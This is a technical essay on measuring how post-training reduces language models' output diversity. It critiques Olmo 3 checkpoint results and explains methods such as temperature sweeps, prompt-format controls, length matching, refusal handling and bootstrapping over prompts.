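*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a 2025 paper by Verine and colleagues, *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, for the claim that sampling temperature cannot recover diversity lost in training. This is too strong as a general rule, because temperature 2 restores the three-option model completely. Whether temperature can restore diversity in a real tuned model depends on how much tuning has reordered its options and how many bad tokens are in its tail.

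The work on calibration doesn't settle whether preference tuning causes the problem. The theorem applies to any model with the assumed shape, and a base model can also have a long tail of bad tokens. Attributing the problem to tuning would require showing that tuned models have worse trade-offs than the models they came from. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning each contribute.

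There is also a mathematical reason why raising a tuned model's temperature may not undo the tuning. The best RLHF solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each whole answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward, then rescales. If the reward rises with the answer's log-probability under the starting model, the result can be the same as squaring the probability of every whole answer and rescaling. This is equivalent to sampling whole sequences at a temperature of 0.5, whereas a decoder applies its temperature to one token at a time.

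The model that begins with A or B shows the difference. It originally gives the complete answer A a probability of 0.6 and each of the four answers that begin with B a probability of 0.1. After squaring and rescaling, A has 0.9 and the others have 0.025 each. Sampling this sharpened model at a token temperature of 2 produces A 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent originally. Restoring the first step would take a temperature of about 5.4. If the four continuations had been unequally likely, the second step would still have needed a temperature of 2, so no single temperature would have restored both steps. Ordinary temperature therefore can't always reverse a loss of diversity, even when the loss consists purely of sharpening.

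Researchers can also compare a model's variety with that of a target, such as people's answers to a survey. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For single choices, C is the sum of the squared probabilities. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the target's, so a value above 1 means the model has too little variety relative to the target, and a value below 1 means it has too much. In the three-option example, with the base model as the target, R is 0.50/0.38, or about 1.3.

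They prove that for a target distribution p and a model distribution q over complete answers,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the difference is 0.12 and the bound is 0.25. If some temperature brings a tuned model's distribution over whole answers close to the base model's, their collision probabilities must therefore be close too. But the theorem gives no reason to think that such a temperature exists. The reverse inference also fails, because the model with the reversed preferences has the same collision probability at temperature 2 as the base model and still has a different distribution.

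The team started with four instruction-tuned models. Three had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, where the team measured program similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The ratios below 1 mean that some tuned models were more varied than the human programmers, so a higher temperature would probably have moved them further from the target. Further SFT on human answers brought the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

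### The Olmo 3 temperature check

The Olmo 3 study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The recommended settings for the base model are temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7, so the study checked whether the shared settings had distorted the base model's scores. Switching the base model from the recommended to the shared settings lowered embedding distance by 11 percent on average, EAD by 18 percent and NLI diversity by 3 percent. By comparison, embedding distance fell by 62 percent between the base model and Think-SFT, a version trained on worked reasoning from two other models. The study concludes that the temperature difference does not explain the diversity gaps.

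The check does answer the objection that the common settings created the loss by inflating the base model's measured diversity. At its own recommended settings, the base model would have looked more varied, and the drop to Think-SFT would have been about 67 percent.

The check changed two settings that work against each other, however, so the 11 percent drop does not isolate the effect of temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduces variety, while raising top-p from 0.7 to 0.95 lets unlikely tokens back in. The second effect is larger in the three-option example, where the base model has 1.94 effective options at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7 but 2.51 at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Something similar may have happened on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, where the base model's embedding distance rose by 10 percent. Lowering the temperature alone would probably have reduced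 the average by more than 11 percent.

The study varied the sampling settings only for the base model, so it doesn't show whether Think-SFT would recover diversity at a higher temperature, which is the question that matters for mode collapse. The study also concludes that the loss cannot be repaired at sampling time alone. That may well be right, but the temperature check is not evidence for it. Testing it would require sampling Think-SFT at several temperatures with top-p fixed and scoring the quality of the answers at each one.

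### How to run a temperature sweep

A sweep tests each model over a range of temperatures, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting. It has to measure quality too, because a model can get almost any diversity score at a very high temperature. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk to one another for 200 rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different words about 36-fold for one model and 21-fold for another. But the embedding distance between independent conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for the first and from 0.27 to 0.04 for the second. They didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so the result isn't evidence about tuning, but it shows that variety in words can rise with temperature while variety in meaning falls.

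The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the temperatures, for example 0.2 to 1.8 in steps of 0.2, and use them for every model. Turn top-p off for the main comparison. If users will sample with top-p, run the sweep again with it and report the order of the two steps.
2. At each setting, draw the same number of answers to the same prompts. Nine temperatures with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts make 72,000 answers per model. Score their diversity and quality, and record the token entropy of the distribution that the sampler actually used.
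3. Plot diversity against quality, with one curve for each model and a label for each temperature.
4. Compare the models at matched quality by reading off both diversity scores at the same quality. If the curves share no quality level, no such comparison is possible, and the report should say so.
5. Compare the models at matched entropy. Find the temperatures at which both have the same total entropy over the same number of tokens, and compare the meanings of their answers there.

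An invented sweep shows what the fourth step can change. Quality is on a scale from 1 to 10, and diversity is embedding distance.

| Temperature | Base quality | Base diversity | Tuned quality | Tuned diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.30 | 8.1 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 7.8 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.52 | 6.7 | 0.29 |
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 5.0 | 0.37 |

At temperature 1.0, tuning appears to have removed 55 percent of the diversity. When the models are compared at a quality of 5.0, the diversity score is 0.40 for the base model and 0.37 for the tuned model, a loss of about 8 percent. At a quality of 5.6, the tuned model is slightly ahead, with about 0.34 by interpolation against 0.30. The table has no base model scores above that quality. A user who needs a quality of 8 gets little variety from the tuned model, but the base model does not reach that quality at any temperature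 in the table.

Choosing temperatures can introduce bias. If an investigator picks each model's best setting from noisy scores, the chosen setting will look better than it is, and the bias grows with the number of settings tried. Trying the same number of settings for every model reduces the problem, as does choosing the matched temperatures on half of the prompts and reporting the scores from the other half.

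Comparing the base and tuned models at temperatures that give them equal entropy helps to locate the diversity loss. If the tuned model's answers are still closer to one another in meaning, more of its randomness goes into wording and less into ideas. If the difference in meaning disappears, the tuned model's sharper probabilities are enough to explain the loss in that measure. Quality scores at those temperatures still matter, because the tuned model may reach the base model's entropy only by sampling bad tokens from the tail of its distribution.

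## Prompt format, answer length, task and sample size

Even with a full temperature sweep, a comparison can misstate the diversity loss if the base and tuned models received different prompts or wrote answers of different lengths. The result also depends on the choice of tasks and the number of answers sampled.

### Prompt format

A chat template is fixed text around the user's message that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and often includes a system message such as "You are a helpful assistant." Developers train chat models on conversations in this format, so these models normally answer in it. A base model given only the line "Write a poem about rain", without a template, may write a poem, add another writing exercise, or continue with a forum post about homework. These outputs differ widely in meaning, so they score as highly diverse even though some are not the poem the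 user wanted.

The usual comparison changes the model and the prompt at the same time. The branching-factor comparison and the OLMo-2 measurements had this problem because only the tuned models received a template.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small tuned models the same instructions, both inside the full chat template and on their own. On six tasks covering common-sense writing, question answering and story completion, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The table shows their embedding distances averaged over the six tasks.

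| Model | Chat template | Bare instruction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.31 | 43% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.41 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.31 | 71% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.25 | 0.34 | 37% |

For three more tasks, the team asked for news items, travel destinations and books, had GPT-4o label each answer, and computed the entropy of the labels. Across all nine tasks and five models, the bare instruction gave the higher score in 41 of 45 cases. The paper defines a normalized entropy that cannot exceed 1 but reports values as high as 4.8, so only the direction of the differences in entropy is informative.

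Yun and colleagues then removed the template in steps for three of the models. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones added little variety. Plain "user:" and "assistant:" labels gave somewhat more, and the bare instruction gave the most. So the exact markers matter less than the signal that an assistant is about to reply. The template also lowered token entropy over the first 50 tokens, and raising the temperature added less variety with the template than without it.

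A bare instruction lacks the format a tuned model learned, and this may itself produce variety. The team tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, on instructions in a chat template. The resulting model solved 39 percent of the school maths problems in GSM8K with the template and 24 percent with a bare instruction, compared with 26 percent for the base model. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 31 to 16 percent without the template, compared with 18 percent for the base model. On these two tests, removing the template cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning, so some of the extra variety may arise because the model has partly gone back to continuing text. However, the bare instruction improved scores on programming and factual questions.

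A second model helps to separate the two explanations. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same instructions without a template and tested it without one, so its training and test formats matched. Its embedding distance averaged 0.51 over the six tasks, compared with 0.42 for the first model with its template and 0.52 with bare instructions. It also solved 44 percent of the GSM8K problems. A model can therefore reach the higher diversity without a format mismatch. On the two short-story tasks, however, the second model showed only about 31 and 18 percent of the first model's gain from bare instructions, so the mismatch probably explains most of the gain there.

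Yun and colleagues did not measure the diversity of any base model, so their results can't show how much of the difference between base and tuned models is due to format. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites their finding but reports no test of it on Olmo 3. Such a test needs both models in both formats. Here is an invented example with embedding distances:

| | Bare instruction | Chat template |
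|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Tuned model | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The usual comparison, from the top left to the bottom right, gives a loss of 45 percent. When both models get the same prompt, the loss is 20 percent for bare instructions and 39 percent inside the template. The 39 percent figure is more relevant to people who use the model as a chatbot, but the 45 percent loss is not entirely due to a change in the model.

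The base model's scores are more trustworthy if someone reads a sample of its outputs and counts how many attempt the task. It also helps to put two or three worked examples in plain text before the instruction, which usually establishes what should come next. The base and preference-tuned models need the same examples, because answers become more similar to the examples in the prompt.

### Whether the variety returns on request

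A low diversity score on a neutral prompt shows what a model does by default. The model may still be able to give other answers when asked.

Asking for creativity had mixed results. When Yun and colleagues added encouragement to be creative inside the template, a small Llama model recovered between half and nearly all of the diversity it had lost relative to the bare instruction on the common-sense and question-answering tasks, but only 9 to 18 percent on the three story tasks. For book recommendations, the request reduced the entropy of the titles by more than half.

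*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes asking for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each, and then drawing from that list. The paper reports more variety in creative writing than with direct prompting. This is useful to someone who wants options, but it doesn't measure the same thing as repeated sampling, because the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues saw the same advantage when they left earlier answers in the conversation. A study that compares a tuned model's lists with a base model's separate answers again changes both the model and the way answers are collected.

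The language in which a model reasons also affects output diversity. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They started the reasoning with a short phrase in one of 15 languages, made the model give its final answer in English, and sampled 15 answers to each of Zhang and colleagues' 100 questions at temperature 0.6. Qwen3-8B's 15 answers fell into an average of 4.3 different groups with English reasoning, 5.4 with the other 14 languages, and 6.2 with Hebrew. Across the four models, the average gain over English was between 0.8 and 1.2 groups, while quality ratings fell by 1 to 2 points out of 100. Mixing languages across the 15 samples increased diversity further.

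So these models could still produce at least some of the answers missing from their default output. Xu and Zhang tested no base models, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning caused those answers to go missing. A base model, too, might give more varied answers if it reasoned in Hebrew.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested models' default behavior separately from their response to requests. They use "default collapse" for a model's concentration on one perspective under neutral prompts, and "steerability loss" for a decline in its ability to adopt another perspective when told to. A model can have default collapse without steerability loss. For example, an assistant may suggest meat dishes by default and still write a good vegan menu when asked.

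Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. For each of six such value dimensions, they fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of 12 runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama-3.1. At checkpoints throughout training, they asked the model new questions, first neutrally and then with an instruction to follow one side. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed each side when told to.

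With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly every new question well before the end of the first epoch. Steerability fell more slowly, and it fell more when a weaker KL penalty let DPO or RLHF move the model further from its starting point. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words, and some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

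The models rarely refused to take the other side. In most failures, they could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged, which suggests that the two losses are separable. Dierking and colleagues trained on deliberately one-sided data, so their results show the effects such training can have, not the extent of those effects in any commercial model.

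A claim that a model *cannot* give varied answers needs at least one test condition in which the model is explicitly asked for them, and the base model should get the same request. If the request restores the variety, the neutral-prompt score is still a valid measure of what most users will see.

### Answer length

The longer answers that tuned models tend to write distort n-gram counts most obviously, but they can also lower embedding distance. A simplified model shows how. Suppose the embedding of an answer is the average of its sentences' embeddings. Each sentence vector has a part that all answers to the prompt share, with squared length s, and an independent random part with squared length 1 − s. Averaging n sentences shrinks the squared length of the random part to (1 − s)/n, so the distance between two answers is about

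distance = 1 − s / [s + (1 − s)/n]

When s is 0.5, the distance is 0.50 for answers of one sentence, 0.20 for four sentences and 0.11 for eight. The longer answers look much more alike even though their sentences are just as varied. The effect should be smaller in practice, because the sentences of a real answer develop the same idea, and averaging them does not remove that idea.

Very long answers cause a different problem because embedding models process a limited amount of text and drop the rest. The Olmo 3 study used all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default processes only the first 384 word pieces, or roughly 300 words. The study's answers on WildBench, a set of real user requests, averaged 872 words. Under this limit, two stories that begin alike and end differently would get a diversity score close to zero.

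Plotting each prompt's change in diversity against its change in average answer length can help show whether length matters in a particular comparison. If diversity fell most on the prompts where the tuned model's answers grew most, length is a likely cause. A flat plot makes that less likely.

There are two common corrections:

- Truncation works as it does for n-gram counts and uses all the samples. But it compares the whole of a short answer with the introduction of a long one, and introductions are often the most formulaic part.
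- Length matching keeps only answers of similar length. For each prompt, the investigator sorts both models' answers into bins, such as 50 to 100 words and 100 to 200 words, keeps equal numbers from each model in every bin, and compares answers only within a bin. This preserves complete answers, but the answers that remain may be unusual. A base model's longest outputs, for example, may be the ones in which it started to ramble.

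The two methods fail in different ways, so a diversity loss that appears with both is fairly convincing. A third method is to ask both models for about 100 words, but this changes the prompt, and a base model may not follow the length instruction.

The Olmo 3 study reports average answer length and embedding distance for each of its 15 tasks. Answers to GSM8K averaged 137 words and had a distance of 0.128. Answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were similar in length, at 142 words, but had a distance of 0.262. The correlation between length and distance across all 15 tasks is about 0.33 and falls to about 0.12 without the creative-writing task. The study concludes that length does not explain which models are more diverse.

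The table supports a narrower conclusion, which is that length does not explain why some *tasks* have more varied answers than others. Each row averages over 13 models, seven of which are the base model and versions trained from it by reinforcement learning alone. An average of this kind can hide a strong effect of length on the comparison between models. Take two invented tasks:

| Task | Base model | Tuned model | Average |
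|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words, 0.50 | 200 words, 0.30 | 150 words, 0.40 |
| B | 100 words, 0.25 | 200 words, 0.15 | 150 words, 0.20 |

The last column shows the same pattern as GSM8K and TruthfulQA, with equal lengths and very different distances. Yet the tuned model writes twice as much as the base model on both tasks and loses 40 percent of the distance on both, and length could account for all of that loss. Ruling this out requires the average length for each model on each task, and preferably a length-matched comparison. The drops in the study are so large that length is unlikely to explain all of them, but the table doesn't show how much it contributes.

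### Task

*LLM Output Homogenization Is Task Dependent* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the task determines both what counts as the same answer and whether sameness is a fault. Two solutions to a maths problem should agree on the result but may reach it by different methods, while two stories should differ in plot or setting, not just in wording.

The average diversity loss depends heavily on which tasks it includes. In the Olmo 3 study, the final Think model had lost 38 percent of the base model's embedding distance on geometry problems and 80 percent on summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset. The table shows four of the tasks. PRISM consists of conversations on contested topics. For the Think model, the distances cover only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

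| Task | Base | Final Think model | Loss | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 70% | Accuracy rose from 56% to 93% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.075 | 79% | Accuracy fell from 10% to 9% |
| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.091 | 78% | A model judge preferred Think to the base model 94% of the time |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 63% | The judge preferred Think 97% of the time |

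On GSM8K, part of the diversity loss came from wrong answers disappearing. But the distance between correct answers still fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so the correct solutions also became more alike. This matters to a teacher who wants several methods, but not to a pupil who wants one clear solution.

A model's answers can become more similar without becoming more accurate, even when the questions have right answers, as happened on TruthfulQA. Taking the most common of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

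A study should therefore report each task separately and choose metrics to suit it. For maths, it could measure accuracy and the variety of methods among correct answers. For contested questions, it could measure the variety of positions taken, and for stories, the variety of plots. A study that averages across tasks should also explain why those tasks belong together.

### Refusals

Stock replies can dominate a diversity score even when the other answers are unaffected. In an early example, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023, *RLCD*) trained LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning on preferences simulated by a larger model. The examples that guided those preferences concerned only harmlessness. Four of the five replies they printed were nearly the same apology, followed by an offer to ask some questions. One of these went to a user who had only mentioned a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta.

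The effect of refusals on embedding distance depends on how often they occur for a given prompt. Let a share f of the answers be the same refusal, let d be the distance between two ordinary answers, and let e be the distance between a refusal and an ordinary answer. Then

distance = (1 − f)² × d + 2f(1 − f) × e

Suppose d is 0.4 and e is 0.8. The distance is 0.40 without refusals, 0.50 when half the answers are refusals, 0.15 when nine in ten are, and 0 when all of them are. Occasional refusals therefore raise the score, while very frequent ones lower it. If a tuned model always refuses 10 percent of the prompts and answers the rest as before, its average falls from 0.40 to 0.36, which looks like a 10 percent loss of diversity.

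Evaluators should label refusals, report their rate, and give the diversity score with and without them. The score without refusals should omit any prompt that either model mostly refuses, so that both models' scores cover the same prompts. The report should mention that the remaining prompts tend to be less sensitive.

### How many answers per prompt

Some metrics depend on K, the number of answers sampled for each prompt, even when the model stays the same. The expected value of average embedding distance does not depend on K, provided the average leaves out comparisons of an answer with itself, because every pair of independent answers to a prompt has the same expected distance. A larger K only makes the estimate less noisy.

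A count of different answers does rise with K. If the model gives answer i with probability p_i, the expected number of different answers is

expected count = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^K]

The Vendi Score rises as well, because a small sample misses some of the answers. Suppose a model chooses among ten equally likely, unrelated answers:

| K | Mean distance | Different answers | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
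| 4 | 0.90 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

Dividing the count by K does not make results comparable across sample sizes. This model would average 6.5 different answers in 10 samples (65 percent) and 7.9 in 15 (53 percent). For the same reason, the percentages that Xu and Zhang report for 15 samples are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' counts for 10.

Sample sizes can also differ within a single study. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 study computed the Vendi Score of the correct answers alone. The base model had about 8.5 correct answers out of 16 and scored 1.7, while the final Think model had about 15 and scored 1.3. Having fewer answers lowers the base model's score, so the real difference is probably larger than 0.4. Drawing the same number of correct answers from each model would remove this bias.

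### Uncertainty

A score based on 500 prompts with 16 answers each contains 60,000 pairwise distances, but these are not independent measurements. Each answer takes part in 15 pairs, and answers to an easy prompt may all be alike while answers to an open one differ. Researchers usually want to know how the models would compare on other prompts of the same kind, so the prompt is the unit to resample.

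The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing a new dataset from the old one with replacement, recalculating the result, and repeating this many times. A small example has five prompts, with the embedding distance for each model already averaged over its answers:

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
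| 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The average loss is 0.13. One draw might be prompts 2, 2, 3, 1 and 5, with an average loss of 0.14. Another might be prompts 1, 3, 3, 5 and 1, with an average of 0.03. Each draw keeps both models' scores for a prompt together, because the comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Over all 3,125 possible draws, the middle 95 percent of the averages run from 0.03 to 0.24, so with five prompts the loss could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. With hundreds of prompts, there are too many possible draws to list, but several thousand random ones are enough.

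A second problem with resampling the answers instead of the prompts is that it creates the repetition the metric is supposed to detect. Drawing 16 answers with replacement usually picks some of them more than once, and each duplicate adds a pair with a distance of zero. On average, this lowers the embedding distance by one sixteenth, or about 6 percent.

More prompts usually help more than more answers per prompt. Suppose the loss varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.12, and sampling 16 answers adds an error of 0.04 to each prompt's score. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is √[(0.12² + 0.04²)/100], or 0.0126. Doubling the answers per prompt reduces it to about 0.0123, while doubling the prompts reduces it to 0.0089 with the same total number of answers. In an extreme case, Yun and colleagues sampled 1,024 news items from a single instruction, which measures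 the spread for that instruction precisely but not how much the result would change with another instruction.

Bootstrapping over prompts also leaves out variation between training runs. If only one model was tuned, the interval applies to that model and not to the training method.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the following details to judge or repeat a measurement of diversity loss:

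- the exact checkpoints, and the full prompt each one received, with the template, system message and any examples
- the temperature, top-p, the order in which the sampler applied them, and the maximum answer length
- the number of prompts, how the investigator chose them, and the number of answers to each
- the metric, with its embedding model or classifier and the length of text it reads
- the scores and quality for each task and model, not only the average
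- the distribution of answer lengths for each model, and how many answers hit the maximum length
- the share of refusals and of outputs that do not attempt the task
- a confidence interval for the difference between the models, with prompts as the resampled unit

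## Finding the training stage that caused the loss

The loss of diversity between a base model and a finished chat model combines the effects of SFT, preference tuning and often RLVR, so it can't be attributed to preference tuning alone. To separate these effects, investigators need a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each stage. They score every checkpoint on the same prompts with the same settings, and the change between two consecutive checkpoints is the effect of the stage between them.

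### Two baselines

Suppose the embedding distance is 0.40 for the base model, 0.20 after SFT and 0.15 after DPO. The finished model has lost 63 percent of the base model's distance. DPO accounts for 0.05 of that loss, which is 13 percent of the base model's distance but 25 percent of the SFT model's.

Comparing the final model with the base model shows how much variety SFT and preference tuning removed together. A developer who already has an SFT model and wants to know how much variety preference tuning will remove needs the SFT model as the baseline. Kirk and colleagues made only the second comparison, because they did not score the base model.

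If only the later checkpoints receive a chat template, the measured effect of SFT includes the template's entire effect, which makes SFT look more harmful relative to DPO than it is.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

The most detailed stage-by-stage measurement so far is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which covers 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, with 500 prompts for most of them. The tasks include summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and contested questions. All the checkpoints descend from one base model, along three lines:

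- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million answers with worked reasoning, written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then RLVR.
- **Instruct** learned from about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning. They came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

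The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, the measured loss depends on the baseline. The loss is 62 percent relative to the base model, but DPO and RL together made no difference on average relative to the SFT checkpoint. The final Instruct model, by contrast, has lost about 45 percent of its SFT checkpoint's distance.

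The study attributes DPO's small effect on Think to its starting model, since SFT had left little variety to remove. But the effect was not simply proportional to the remaining variety, because DPO removed about 11 percent of it in Think and 37 percent in Instruct. There may be a minimum level of variety, since answers to the same question share a subject and can become only so similar. The preference data also differed. The Instruct data used the same pool of prompts with reasoning turned off, and added longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Nobody has trained either line's SFT model on the other line's preference pairs.

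### Where the Instruct line really started

Instruct-SFT did not start from the base model. Its developers trained it from Think-SFT, which had already lost most of its variety. As a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, the full sequence is:

| Base | Think-SFT | Instruct-SFT | Instruct-DPO | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

So the −38 in the earlier table is a partial recovery from −62. The second round of SFT raised diversity by 24 points on average. Embedding distance rose on 13 of the 15 tasks and fell on two, IFEval and WildBench. The experiment doesn't directly measure what the Instruct data would do to a base model. Instruct-SFT might have lost less than 38 percent if it had been trained from the base model, because some of the narrowing from Think-SFT may have survived the retraining.

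The Olmo 3 study reports that Think collapses at SFT and Instruct at DPO, but the Instruct result depends on the baseline. If we measure Instruct-SFT against the base model, SFT has the largest loss on nine tasks and DPO on six. If we measure it against Think-SFT, the model its training started from, DPO has the largest loss on 12 tasks.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. These are some of the Instruct line's changes, again as a percentage of the base model's distance:

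| Task | Base to Instruct-SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing programs) | −73 | −4 | 0 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| TruthfulQA | −8 | −48 | −12 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −39 | +21 | −37 |

On GSM8K, DPO increased diversity, and RL then removed the gain. The study suggests that the reward for correct answers pushed the model towards one dominant way of solving each problem.

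### Reinforcement learning in the two lines

The RL stage raised diversity slightly in Think and lowered it in Instruct. The study notes that this stage had no KL penalty and concludes that RL without one can partly reverse the narrowing from DPO. But Instruct was trained with the same RL method, also without a penalty, and its diversity fell, so removing the penalty is not enough to restore diversity. Each line is also a single training run, so a change of four or five points might not recur in a second run.

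The 93 percent for RL-Zero is also easy to misread, because these models improved much less than the others on most tasks, and training that changes a model little will preserve its diversity. Their GSM8K accuracy was between 50 and 61 percent, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the final Think model, and a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. A large gain in quality doesn't always reduce the average distance between answers, though. An RL-Zero model trained longer on code went from solving 2 percent of the HumanEval problems per attempt to 67 percent, while its embedding distance rose from 0.41 to 0.44.

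The study also argues that narrower rewards remove more diversity, but its evidence for this is weak. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's distance, and the one rewarded for code kept 88 percent. Much of that gap comes from CRUXEval, where the instruction-following model's distance roughly doubled. Without CRUXEval, the figures are 93 and 89 percent, and the model trained with the general mixture of rewards kept 87 percent, less than either.

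### Stories with more varied words and less varied content

On WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit, word counts and embeddings give opposite results for the same Think stories.

| Checkpoint | EAD | Embedding distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 |
| Think-SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Think-DPO | 0.83 | 0.21 | 2.6 |
| Final Think | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 |

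Anyone who measured only EAD would have reported that training more than tripled diversity. The study concludes that the tuned models express the same content in varied wording.

Repetition within the base model's stories is probably a second cause of the rise in EAD. EAD here covers sequences of up to five words, so a score of 0.23 means that the base model must have repeated the same long phrases many times. Base models sometimes fall into loops, especially at a temperature as low as the study's 0.6. If that happened here, much of the rise comes from less repetition within each story, and it is weak evidence about whether wording differs between stories. Scoring each story separately would show how much repetition there was.

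The same failures could also have raised the base model's embedding distance, but the drop from 0.54 to 0.24 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The split between diversity of wording and diversity of meaning also appears on only some tasks. From the base model to the final Think model, embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks, while EAD rose on ten and fell on five (GSM8K, MATH-Algebra, HumanEval, MBPP and XSum).

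### Turning off the reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself make their answers more alike. To test this, the study started each reply with an empty reasoning section so that the model went straight to its answer. It reports that diversity did not recover and concludes that the loss lies in the model's weights rather than in the format of its replies.

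This holds for most of the tasks. On GSM8K, for example, the final Think model's embedding distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, although its accuracy dropped from 93 to 75 percent without reasoning. Removing reasoning made stories slightly more varied, raising the distance from 0.199 to 0.245, but this was still far below the base model's 0.540. On HumanEval, removing reasoning reduced the distance by about half.

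Only summarization recovered, according to the study's own scores, although the study states that no task did. In the table, quality is the percentage of comparisons in which a model judge preferred the summary to a reference.

| Task | Distance: base | Think | Think without reasoning | Quality: base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 26% | 38% | 13% |
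| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 48% | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 27% | 96% | 74% |

On CNN/DailyMail, the model's distance is 67 percent lower than the base model's with reasoning, but only 21 percent lower without it. Without reasoning, its summaries are about the same quality as the base model's, and the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries, since the model never learned to work this way. Turning off the reasoning therefore doesn't help someone who wants summaries that are both good and varied. Still, the result means that the format of the reply affects measured diversity on some tasks, so the weights don't fully explain the loss.

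### Separating the data from the method

The Olmo 3 study's central claim is that the composition of the training data strongly affects where diversity is lost. The results fit this, and two teachers with similar habits are a plausible reason for the steep drop in Think-SFT. However, the two lines differ in more than the number of teachers: only one dataset has reasoning, the DPO pairs differ, and Instruct-SFT starts from Think-SFT. This design can therefore show only that the losses "co-vary" with the data, which is how the study mostly describes them. The study also covers only one model family at one size.

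A crossed experiment would separate the effect of the SFT starting point from the effect of the preference data. Researchers would train two SFT models from the same base model, one on the narrow data and the other on the broad data, and then run DPO on each model with each of two sets of preference pairs. This takes two SFT runs and four DPO runs. If DPO removes more diversity from the broad SFT model with both sets of pairs, the starting point matters. If one set of pairs removes more diversity from both SFT models, the preference data matter. Repeating each run with a different random seed would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

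### Why another study blamed DPO

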